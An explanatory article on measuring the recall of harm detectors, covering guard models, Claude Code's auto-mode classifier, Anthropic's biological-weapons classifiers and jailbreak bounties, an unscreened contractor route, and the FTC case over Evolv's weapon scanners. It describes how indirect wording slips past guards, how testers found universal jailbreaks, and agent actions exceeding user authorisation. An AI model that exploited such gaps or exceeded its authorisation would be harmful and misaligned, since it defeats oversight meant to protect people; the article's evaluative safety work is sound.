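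Linking a known death to a chatbot account is also difficult, because the death certificate has a name while the account may have only an email address. The company may find out only if relatives search the person's phone, the police ask for records or the family sues. Those cases are not a random sample. Suppose 100 users die by suicide and the detector had flagged 60 of them, a recall of 60%. If families who received no warning are more likely to complain, the company might hear about 3 of the flagged users and 10 of the others, and recall would appear to be 23%. If instead its alerts had put it in touch with families, it might hear about 15 flagged users and 2 others, and recall would appear to be 88%.

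Health authorities could solve part of this problem by matching death records with the accounts of users who had agreed to it. The sample would have to be very large. If 1 user in 10,000 died by suicide in a year, a group of 100,000 volunteers would include about 10 deaths. If a detector had flagged 6 of them, its recall could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. Volunteers may also differ from other users.

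The alert is meant to prevent deaths, so each success would remove a correctly flagged person from the count. The company couldn't easily avoid this with a silent trial, because a teenager writing alone at night may have nobody watching them, while hospital patients in a silent trial still have doctors and nurses. The company could safely test a new detector in the background while the old one kept sending alerts, but any deaths those alerts prevented would still be missing from the outcomes.

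The company can still investigate the deaths it hears about. For each one, it can check whether and when the detector flagged the person's conversations, and which earlier messages should have triggered it. A flag on the final message, too late for anyone to respond, should count as a miss.

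## Guard models whose recall changes with threshold, wording and policy

A company can learn something about a detector's recall before harm occurs by running the detector on examples that someone has already labelled. A guard model is a separate classifier that screens what users ask a chatbot and what the chatbot answers. Most published recall figures for guard models come from tests on labelled examples. Llama Guard 3, which supplied the verdicts in the SCARCE experiments, is one of several guard models that developers can download and add to their products.

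### How a benchmark produces a recall figure

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled examples. The tester counts how many of the harmful examples the guard flags at a given threshold, so the result depends heavily on how the examples were chosen.

Test builders seldom draw harmful examples at random from real traffic, because there are too few. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2023), Markov, Zhang and colleagues reported that 0.04% of the prompts OpenAI sampled involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. To find enough training examples, OpenAI used an earlier version of its classifier to pick out likely cases and had a language model write others. Many test sets rely on similar methods. Markov and colleagues also found that classifiers trained only on public collections did poorly on OpenAI's traffic, where prompts were usually much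 longer.

The same guard can therefore have very different recall on different benchmarks. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple trained a guard based on the language model Llama-3-8B and ran it on nine public test sets. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless examples, its recall was 13% on the hardest set and 78% on the easiest, so a recall figure means little without the name of the test set.

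### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Any guard can reach 100% recall by flagging everything. To compare guards fairly, researchers often fix the false-positive rate and measure recall in three steps:

1. Score all the harmless examples.
2. Set the threshold so that only 1% of them score above it.
3. Count the share of harmful examples that score above the same threshold.

The harmless examples affect measured recall even though they don't appear in its definition. If many of them resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program, the threshold has to be higher and fewer harmful examples will score above it. Small test sets also make the threshold unreliable, because with 300 harmless examples, the three highest scores determine it.

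Chegini and colleagues tested their guard both when it gave its verdict immediately and when it wrote out its reasoning first.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 19.8% | 3.7% |

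A developer who looked only at accuracy would turn reasoning on and, at a 1% false-positive rate, lose about two-thirds of the guard's recall. This loss doesn't show at the default threshold because that threshold allows so many false alarms. The reasoning version there flags 77% of harmful examples but also 15.3% of harmless ones, which would be about 1.5 million false alarms a day on a service with 10 million daily conversations.

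Reasoning increased the guard's confidence in its verdicts, including wrong ones. One harmless message's score rose from 9% to 99% during reasoning. When some harmless messages score close to the maximum, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them also misses most harmful messages. Larger models built for reasoning showed the same pattern, but all of them date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Averaging the scores from the two versions generally worked at least as well as using the better one in a related task, detecting answers that a source document doesn't support.

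### When the mix of harms changes

As the example of the image classifier showed, recall doesn't change just because harm becomes more common. It does change when the kinds of harm change, because overall recall is a weighted average:

recall = Σ wₖ × rₖ

Here *wₖ* is the share of harmful items that belong to kind *k*, and *rₖ* is the guard's recall on that kind. Suppose a guard catches 95% of familiar kinds of harm and 40% of new kinds. If new kinds make up a tenth of all harm, then

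recall = 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 40% = 89.5%

If they grow to half of all harm,

recall = 0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 40% = 67.5%

The guard now misses about 32 of every 100 harmful items instead of about 10, although nobody has changed the guard or its threshold. Rerunning the original benchmark would give the same result, since its examples haven't changed either. Engineers call such a change in the mix *distribution shift*.

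The formula also shows the limits of an old test. If a guard has 95% recall on the kinds of harm that make up 80% of the total, and is untested on the rest, its overall recall could be from 76% to 96%.

In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) measured recall separately for several such groups. The study tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms on platforms with young users. Language models wrote 2,332 test cases, about half of them harmful, in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of languages, including Surzhyk, which combines Ukrainian and Russian. Tuteliq's maker had engaged the company that commissioned and paid for the study, but according to Tuzhykov it could only correct factual errors in the manuscript.

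One might expect lower recall outside English, but the study found none. The service flagged 88.6% of harmful English cases, 92.6% of those originally written in Ukrainian and 97.9% of those in Surzhyk. False alarms were more common in original Ukrainian text than in English, at 4.3% against 1.3%. Recall varied much more with who was speaking:

| Speaker | Harmful cases | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
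| Perpetrator | 814 | 774 | 95.1% |
| Victim of ongoing harm | 258 | 232 | 89.9% |
| Third party reporting ongoing harm | 107 | 68 | 63.6% |
| All | 1,179 | 1,074 | 91.1% |

Third-party reports make up only 9% of the harmful cases, so they have little effect on overall recall. On a page where pupils report what they see happening to classmates, such reports might make up half. If the other two groups kept their relative sizes, overall recall would be about 79%. Tuzhykov did not test Tuteliq's special settings for reports of harm, so a correctly configured reporting page might do better.

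Some of the misses occurred simply because the threshold was too high. In the English gambling cases, every harmful message had a higher risk score than every harmless one, yet the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones. A lower threshold would have caught them all without a false alarm on this test. Recall can also change quickly when a vendor updates its software. Tuteliq released new versions almost daily during the study. One version flagged 90.5% of all the harmful cases in its last run, and the next day's version flagged 94.3%.

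### A rule the guard never learned

A guard's recall can also fall when the company using it changes its definition of harm, as OpenAI did when it loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. A developer who downloads a guard starts with a similar mismatch, because the guard learned someone else's definition of harm.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested three guards on an added rule that prohibits an assistant from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing harmful. Two of the guards were trained only to recognise harmful content. On one of the study's two test sets, their recall was about 12 points lower on the added rule than on the rules they were trained on. The third guard, WildGuard, was trained on a similar rule, and its recall on the added rule was 91%.

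Sandoval and Topcu then corrected the guards without retraining them. They labelled examples under the new policy and trained a small additional model that used a guard's internal signals to estimate how likely each verdict was to be wrong. The system reversed any verdict estimated to be more likely wrong than right. For both guards, this brought recall on the added rule to within 1.8 points of recall on the learned rules, although a gap remained on the other test set.

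For Beaver, one of the two guards that had not learned the rule, the correction caught 81% of the violations the guard had missed under the whole policy but raised the false-positive rate from 1.8% to 8.8%. A language model had supplied the labels, so these results measure agreement with how that model applied the policy. When human labels were used instead, the correction improved overall accuracy in four of six combinations of guard and test set and lowered it in the other two.

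The same estimates can warn of new kinds of harm without labels, because an unfamiliar kind tends to make the guard's verdicts look less reliable. In 100 simulations, Sandoval and Topcu gradually added a kind of harm that the small model had not seen in training. Their alarm went off every time, but typically only after the new kind had grown to 11.5% of all traffic. In the chatbot example, all harmful conversations together make up 0.001% of traffic, so this alarm would be unlikely to detect a new kind.

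### What a guard adds to the model's own refusals

Chatbots refuse many harmful requests by themselves. A guard that blocks a request the chatbot would have refused anyway prevents nothing. A better measure of what it prevents is its recall on the requests that the model would have answered:

added recall = harmful requests the model would answer and the guard flags / harmful requests the model would answer

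To calculate it, testers first run the model without the guard to find out which harmful requests it answers. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* did this with 647 harmful requests from three public collections and Google's Gemma-4-31B model. The paper collected eight responses to each request and counted the request as answered if at least one gave the harmful help. Each request came in three versions that asked for the same thing but differed in how openly they stated the aim.

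Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests in the bluntest wording and 340 in the most indirect. The guards also did worse on indirect wording, and worst on the requests that Gemma answered. Their thresholds, set to flag 1% of ordinary messages, were the same throughout:

| Guard | Recall, blunt wording | Recall, indirect wording: refused by Gemma | Recall, indirect wording: answered by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
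| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 63% | 55% |

On indirect requests, gpt-oss-safeguard had the highest added recall of the four, but a developer choosing by the first column would rank it last. Public test sets make this mistake more likely. Of the 647 original requests, 335 were blunt, 298 direct and 14 indirect, so a benchmark built from them consists almost entirely of wording that Gemma and the guards handle well.

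Combining guards didn't solve the problem. The study tested seven monitors, including three that read Gemma's internal signals instead of the text. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered softer versions of them. The best single monitor missed 153 of these, while all seven together missed 184 at the same 1% false-positive rate. Keeping the combined rate at 1% required a stricter threshold for each monitor, and the monitors tended to miss the same requests.

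Retraining worked better. Training Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings raised its added recall on indirect requests from 24% to 89%, measured on requests left out of training. The retrained model also flagged 9% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as the one about the frozen program, up from 0.4%.

Added recall depends on the model as well as the guard. A second model, Qwen3-32B, answered 482 of the indirect requests, and gpt-oss-safeguard was about as likely to catch those as the ones Qwen3-32B refused. A company that replaces its chatbot therefore has to measure added recall again, even if it keeps the same guard. The study covered only single requests in English, so the figures may not apply to long conversations.

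Added recall is the right measure for a guard that blocks harmful answers. A guard that alerts people to dangerous users needs high recall on refused requests too, because a refused request can still be a warning sign. A guard that does both jobs can be much better at one than the other.

### A few real cases and many synthetic ones

Synthetic examples cost little to produce but may be easier to catch than real ones. Tuzhykov checked for this by having language models from three companies write harmful messages. Recall was 93.6% on the Anthropic messages and 89.5% on the Google messages, which together made up nearly all the cases. On a small control group from Alibaba's model, recall was 67.9% (19 of 28, 95% interval 49% to 82%). Tuzhykov planned to include human-written messages but ran out of time, so nobody knows which of these figures is closest to the service's recall on real messages.

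A large test set can also contain very few examples of one kind of harm. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes a detector for instructions that attackers hide in documents an AI assistant reads. It labels each document safe, suspicious or malicious. Its headline recall is 99.4%, based on 311 malicious examples. The test set included only six suspicious examples, and the detector labeled one of them correctly, a recall of 17% with an interval of 3% to 56%.

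The detector labelled four of the other five malicious, so a rule that sends everything not labelled safe to a person would have caught five of the six. The exact confidence interval would still run from 36% to nearly 100%, so the test is weak evidence of how well the detector catches suspicious documents. Rai also tried the detector on 300 documents that contained false facts instead of hidden instructions, and it flagged 2 (0.7%). Rai had not designed it for that threat, but a buyer who saw only the 99.4% could easily assume that it covered both.

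Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results on real and synthetic examples. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead without the user's approval. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions and clears those it classifies as safe.

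| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage flagged. With both stages, recall is 83% on the real actions (Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number") and about 94% on the synthetic ones.

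With about 9 misses among 52 actions, the exact 95% interval for the miss rate is 8% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic set is about 4% to 7%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the sets contain different kinds of harm. Most of the real misses that Anthropic examined were errors about permission. For example, the classifier correctly classed a deletion as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. Permission is less often in question when secrets are sent to an outside address. To tell whether the difference comes from the kind of harm or from the use of synthetic examples, Anthropic would need real and synthetic examples of the same kind of harm.

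The true miss rate on real actions may be higher than 17%, because the 52 examples came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognise. *Measuring the Permission Gate* found a miss rate well above 17% on a test with deliberately ambiguous instructions.

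*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the miss rate on synthetic attacks from outside testers later fell from 12% to 7% after improvements to the classifier. Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the rate on real traffic, because the testers designed the attacks to find failures.

The later post also describes a test of human reviewers. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and replaced one of the approval requests each saw with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and trained safety reviewers would probably do better. But an escalation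 rule that sends people a long series of mostly harmless flags puts them in a similar position.

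## Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers and red-teaming for misses

Anthropic had 52 real examples to test auto mode on, but it has hardly any for the classifiers that stop people from using Claude to develop biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Few people try, so a random sample of conversations would almost never contain an attempt. The company also can't wait to see which cases it missed, as hospitals do with sepsis. So it relies on artificial requests and on *red-teaming*, which means asking or paying people to search for harmful requests that get through.

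### What the classifiers do

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the classifiers as language models that read users' messages and Claude's answers in real time and block answers that would help someone make a biological weapon. More powerful classifiers check the traffic afterwards for people who got past the first ones. Customers with a legitimate need can apply for access without the blocking, and staff vet them by hand.

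The training method comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). It starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes requests and answers of each kind, other software translates, rewords and disguises them, and the classifiers learn from the results. The classifier that checks Claude's answers updates its score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

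McPhillips reports for CNN that Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity and identified about 35 research efforts that might have been concerning. Those are too few to find by random sampling, and the count excludes any that Anthropic missed.

### The tests of 2025

For the original study, Sharma and colleagues chose 405 people from 800 applicants. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Each received ten forbidden questions and tried to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a subject. The reward for one was up to $15,000, and payments totaled $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

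Another language model graded the answers, counting each as a success if it contained at least half as much of the important detail as answers from a model without safeguards. Testers submitted 113 reports. None succeeded on all ten questions, but nine succeeded on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

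The classifiers in that study also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made them impractical to deploy. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. In tests with artificial attacks, 86% succeeded without classifiers and fewer than 5% succeeded with them. The 5,681 attacks in the held-out part of the test set were all disguised versions of the same ten questions, so the result is better evidence that the classifiers catch unfamiliar disguises than that they catch unfamiliar subjects.

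Testers did get past the classifiers in a later public challenge, which used eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 testers passed the first question and four of them passed all eight. The fastest of the four took an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. The answers they got usually contained less detail than an unguarded model's, perhaps because testers moved on to the next question as soon as they passed. The classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller than those in the challenge and had to cause fewer false alarms, so they may have been easier to get past.

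### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer system. A detector that uses very little compute checks the model's internal signals during every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of the traffic, to a larger classifier that evaluates each answer together with the question. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

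Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack this system and three earlier ones. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got adequate answers to more than five of eight questions. The intervals below are exact 95% intervals for the counts.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 19 (10 to 32) | 4 |
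| Single classifier reading questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 (1 to 32) | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 9 (3 to 21) | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5 (0.1 to 28) | 0 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but there is only weak evidence that it is harder to beat than the previous generation. If both were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the new one would happen about 15% of the time. The questions and payments also changed partway through the series.

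Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using a lot of effort and automated tools. The zero in its last column therefore covers only what the bounty participants found. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

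Test results for one version of a classifier may not hold for the next. After releasing the model Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it to block fewer harmless requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a check that the new classifier still generally responds to harmful content. Attacks collected against the old version can contribute to such a check, but testers didn't design them to beat the new one. Sharma and colleagues give the same warning about their own improved classifiers, which did well on attacks written for an earlier system.

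### Why red-teaming gives no recall figure

A successful attack proves that the classifiers miss something. Unlike misses in a random sample, successful attacks can't be used to estimate the miss rate, because testers don't choose their messages as real users do. Testers look for weaknesses, repeat what nearly works and abandon what fails.

The denominator of the table's rate per million attempts includes every probe and failed attempt, so the rate isn't a miss rate. If a tester sends 10,000 messages before finding a method that works, then uses it 100 times without being blocked, the classifiers have stopped nearly all of the tester's messages, but their recall on requests that use the working method is zero.

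Suppose also that a service receives 1,000 real requests for help with a weapon in a year. People who ask openly send 990 of them, and the classifiers block them all. The other ten come from one capable person with a working jailbreak, and all ten get through. Recall is 99%, yet the only capable attacker gets everything they asked for. Recall averaged over requests is a poor measure when one person's success could matter more than all the blocked requests.

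An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to get past the classifiers, but can also be easier to notice. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. They would also set off the classifiers nearly 300 times. If the system sent those flags to a person as well as blocking the requests, the company would have hundreds of chances to notice the attacker. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a plan to keep data from Anthropic's most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch weapons work that looks harmless in any single request.

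Successful attacks can also supply test cases for a second detector. Anthropic planned to run its after-the-fact monitoring on the bounty systems to see how well it identifies testers who get past the real-time classifiers. If it identified 10 of 13 successful testers, its recall on them would be 77%, with a confidence interval of 46% to 95%. This would measure recall only for attackers who resemble paid testers.

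### Hours as a measure of strength

Safe makers similarly can't say what share of burglars a safe will stop, so they have laboratories measure how long a skilled person with tools takes to break in. The 33 hours in the public challenge are the same kind of measurement. Anthropic offers $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, and calculates that the top payment would come to $520 an hour for someone who needed 50 hours.

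The 50-hour average covers only the four people who finished and leaves out the time spent by the other 335 who passed the first question. Dividing everybody's hours by the number of successes would better reflect the total effort behind each success. The fastest time is also a limited measure, since it tends to fall as more people take part. With ten times as many testers, somebody would probably have finished in under 33 hours.

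Testers' hours may overstate or understate the effort a real attacker would need. Testers received feedback on which answers were good enough, whereas a novice trying to make a weapon couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. But testers had an incentive to stop once they had earned the payment, and a government or a determined group could spend far more than a few weeks.

The effort of finding a jailbreak also protects the system only until someone shares the method. A jailbreak that took one person 50 hours may take the next person minutes to copy, which is why Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for shared jailbreaks. Copying may take longer than that, since testers who had already answered seven of the eight questions in the public challenge still needed at least three more hours to answer the last one.

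### When nobody succeeds

The rule of three can also give a rough upper limit on the success rate of a search that found nothing, using hours of work instead of documents. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. If such jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate, that rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,736 hours, or about one every 580 hours. At that rate, 100 equally skilled people who each spent two 40-hour weeks on it could expect about 14 successes. An unsuccessful search can be weak evidence that everyone in a large group would fail, even when it is good evidence that a single person would struggle.

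The assumption of a constant rate is also generous. In the original study, 183 people spent 4,720 hours in total, an average of about 26 hours each. The four who completed the public challenge all needed at least 33 hours. The two systems were different, but the comparison suggests that many of the original testers may have stopped before people start to succeed. The same total hours may also teach testers much less when split among many people than when spent by one person.

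Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it expects that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so its case doesn't depend on stopping every harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. An attacker who can retry failed steps would do much better.

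Sources also disagree about how many answers an attacker needs. Anthropic admits that its protection is weaker against someone who needs only a little help. Thezvi argues that a group might be held back by only one or two problems, so a single conversation could make a large difference. If so, the partial successes that these studies exclude from their headline results matter much more.

### Kinds of miss that nobody has found yet

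A red team that finds many misses can use the Good–Turing estimate, described earlier for abuse images, to judge how much it has left to discover. Suppose testers sort 200 misses by kind, and 30 are the only one of their kind. The chance that the next miss will be of a new kind is then about 30/200, or 15%.

If the 200 findings are put in random order, the last one is new only if its kind appears nowhere among the other 199. That is true of 30 of the findings, and each finding is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is new is 30/200. The chance that the 201st finding is new should be about the same.

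The estimate is still rough with 200 findings. If 15 other kinds appeared exactly twice, its approximate 95% interval would be 8% to 22%. The estimate is useless when there are very few findings. For example, the final system in Cunningham and colleagues' study had one high-risk vulnerability, which was necessarily the only one of its kind, so the estimated chance that the next will be new is 100%.

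Software engineers use the same estimate in *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Suppose a million inputs have caused no crash, and 20 kinds of behaviour have each occurred exactly once. The chance that the next input will produce any new behaviour is about 20 in a million. A first crash would be new behaviour, so the chance that the next input causes one should be no higher. Engineers can then decide whether more testing is worthwhile, even though they have found no faults.

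The calculation assumes that each finding is an independent draw from the same population and that people sort the findings consistently. Random inputs from an unchanging fuzzer come close to this. Human attackers don't, for several reasons:

- Testers copy one another. If someone publishes a method and 100 colleagues repeat it, the count rises to 300 findings, of which 30 are still the only one of their kind. The estimate falls from 15% to 10%, although nobody has explored anything new.
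- Bounties reward novelty. If a company pays only the first person to report a method, the others have no reason to report it again. Nearly every kind then appears once, and the estimate is too high.
- The company repairs what testers find. Attackers then move on to methods that used to be unnecessary, so the old findings come from a population that no longer exists.
- Categories are partly a matter of taste. Someone who sorts the 200 findings into five broad families may have no family with a single member, which gives an estimate of zero.

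Even a sound estimate would apply only to the next finding by the same testers using the same methods. It wouldn't give the share of real attacks that the classifiers miss, or show whether an undiscovered kind is more dangerous than the known ones. It is probably most useful for deciding when to change the search. If a team keeps finding the same few kinds, the company may learn more by hiring different people than by paying for more hours.

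### Eleven months without classifiers

Testers look for ways to get past a classifier, so nearly all the evidence above concerns traffic that a classifier screened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed that a large amount of traffic had gone unscreened for most of a year.

The traffic came from contractors who chat with Claude and rate its answers, which Anthropic uses to improve its models. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, and lasted until April 2026. Contractor traffic carried a software setting, intended only for internal use, that turned off the blocking. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, often by methods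 that Anthropic considers too weak to stop even the less capable attackers.

The same setting turned off the logging of flags. No reviewer received a flag from this traffic, so a rule requiring a person to review every flag would never have been broken. Logging might have exposed the problem much sooner. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on ordinary traffic, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,000 flags. Contractors' conversations differ from ordinary ones, but anyone counting flags by traffic source would have noticed that this source had none.

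Recall measured on screened traffic contains no information about a gap like this. Suppose that 100 dangerous conversations take place in a year and that recall on screened traffic is 95%:

| Dangerous conversations on screened routes | On unscreened routes | Measured recall | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 95% | 95 |
| 80 | 20 | 95% | 76 |
| 20 | 80 | 95% | 19 |

The company measures 95% in every row. The last row shows what might happen if attackers learned about the unscreened route, since using it takes less skill than finding a jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

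### Searching the old conversations

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could look for misuse afterwards. It instructed another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to flag harmful biological content in everything the contractors had written. According to Constantin, the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platform, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clear sign of concerning misuse.

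That is reassuring about the kinds of misuse that Sonnet 5 recognises. If its recall were 50% and it judged each transcript independently, it would have had a 97% chance of flagging at least one of five concerning transcripts. But if an attacker disguised their work, Sonnet 5 might have missed all five for the same reason. The review replaced one detector with another whose recall on this traffic is also unknown.

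The red-teaming transcripts deserve a more thorough review than a sample of 30. Red-teamers have a plausible reason to ask about weapons, and Anthropic had identified the job as a way for an attacker to gain access. None of the 30 transcripts drawn at random from the 378 was concerning, but at 95% confidence, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be. Reading the other 348 would have taken a modest amount of work.

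According to ai.rud.is's summary, Anthropic also argues that useful help with a biological weapon takes sustained contact over weeks, not a handful of exchanges. This argument is weaker for the contractors than for jailbreaks, because the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each and, Constantin reports, the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations. Most were surely doing ordinary paid work, but they had enough time and access on the platform to get sustained help. The case for low risk therefore depends mainly on the transcript review and on how few people want to make such weapons.

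In February 2026, nine months into the gap, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low. In August it raised its February rating to low. Its main concern was that a mistake this large made it more likely that there were others it hadn't discovered. Thezvi agrees, and adds that there would be a good chance that anyone who claimed to have beaten the classifiers had bypassed them instead.

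Contractors had already found another way around the safeguards in April 2026. They used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key that gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic stopped the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. According to thezvi, the key allowed unrestricted conversations, and the company checked the logs for misuse.

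Red-teaming can find such faults if testers attack the whole service and not only the classifier. In the original study, one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced the success to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. A company can also check coverage without hiring anyone, by taking a blatant, made-up request that the classifier always blocks and sending it through every route each day. This test wouldn't measure recall, but it would have exposed the fault on the contractors' platform on the first day.

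## How detection guarantees are worded, from Evolv's scanners to chatbot laws

A school can test a weapon scanner by having a staff member carry a knife through every entrance, much as Anthropic could have tested its unscreened route. Before buying one, though, the school depends largely on the seller's description. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, sued Evolv Technologies over its description of Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner that more than 800 schools were using. The two sides had already agreed to settle, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

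### What Evolv advertised and what got through

Evolv's Express scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people carry. Its selling point was that visitors could walk through without emptying their pockets or taking off their backpacks. According to the FTC, Evolv falsely claimed that the scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, be more accurate than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70%.

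Truth in Advertising, an American watchdog, tracked changes in Evolv's wording. In September 2022 Evolv said its scanners created "weapons-free zones". Two months later it called these "safe zones", and by November 2023 it called them "safer zones".

In October 2022 a student was stabbed at a school with Express scanners, which had reportedly failed to detect the seven-inch knife. Officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. If that is the share of harmless people who set off an alarm, a school with 1,000 pupils would search about 500 of them every morning. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to find more knives, but told schools that it would still miss some and might require more staff.

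Evolv had some measurements by then. In 2021, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, a university research centre, had tested Express at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* reports that Evolv released a favourable 25-page report on the test and withheld a 52-page one, which was mistakenly made public in response to a records request. In the longer report, recall for knives was 58%. Truth in Advertising adds that recall was 92% for certain pistols, and that the testers recommended "full-transparency to potential customers".

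The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the two counts in the FTC's complaint. The first concerned Evolv's claims about its scanner, which allegedly failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings. The second alleged that Evolv had called the research centre that tested the scanner "fully independent" without disclosing that the company had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences.

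### The order and what came after

The court approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), allows Evolv to make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, cost or testing if they are not misleading and it already has reliable evidence for them. NBC Chicago and the EFF, a digital-rights group, both describe the order more broadly, as a ban on any statement about how well the scanners work. Evolv could lawfully advertise that Express found 58% of knives in a stated test, if the test was sound. It could also choose not to publish a detection rate, because the order doesn't require it to make any claims.

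Schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 had 60 days to cancel them, unless they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days or had bought 15 or more scanners. The court prescribed the exact text of the notice to schools. It included the FTC's view that some of Evolv's marketing was misleading, but no detection rates.

Evolv (2024) disagreed with the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It described the case as a dispute about "past marketing language" and was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". That is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which alleged that the scanner didn't reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, although the settlement left that allegation unproven.

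Evolv (2025) later announced that 60 of the 65 eligible customers had kept their contracts, and that four of the 65 had added scanners. This is evidence that most schools were satisfied, but not that the scanners had high recall. A school sees the false alarms and the weapons its staff confiscate, but it rarely learns about a knife that a pupil carries in and takes home.

New York City's subway trial of the scanners had the same limitation. According to the EFF, 2,749 scans led to 118 false alarms and the discovery of 12 knives and no guns. If the scanner found all 12 knives, its precision was 12/130, or 9%. Nobody can calculate recall from these counts, because they leave out weapons on people who set off no alarm. Evolv's claim to have "detected and stopped" more than 355,000 weapons since 2022 also leaves out any weapons its scanners missed.

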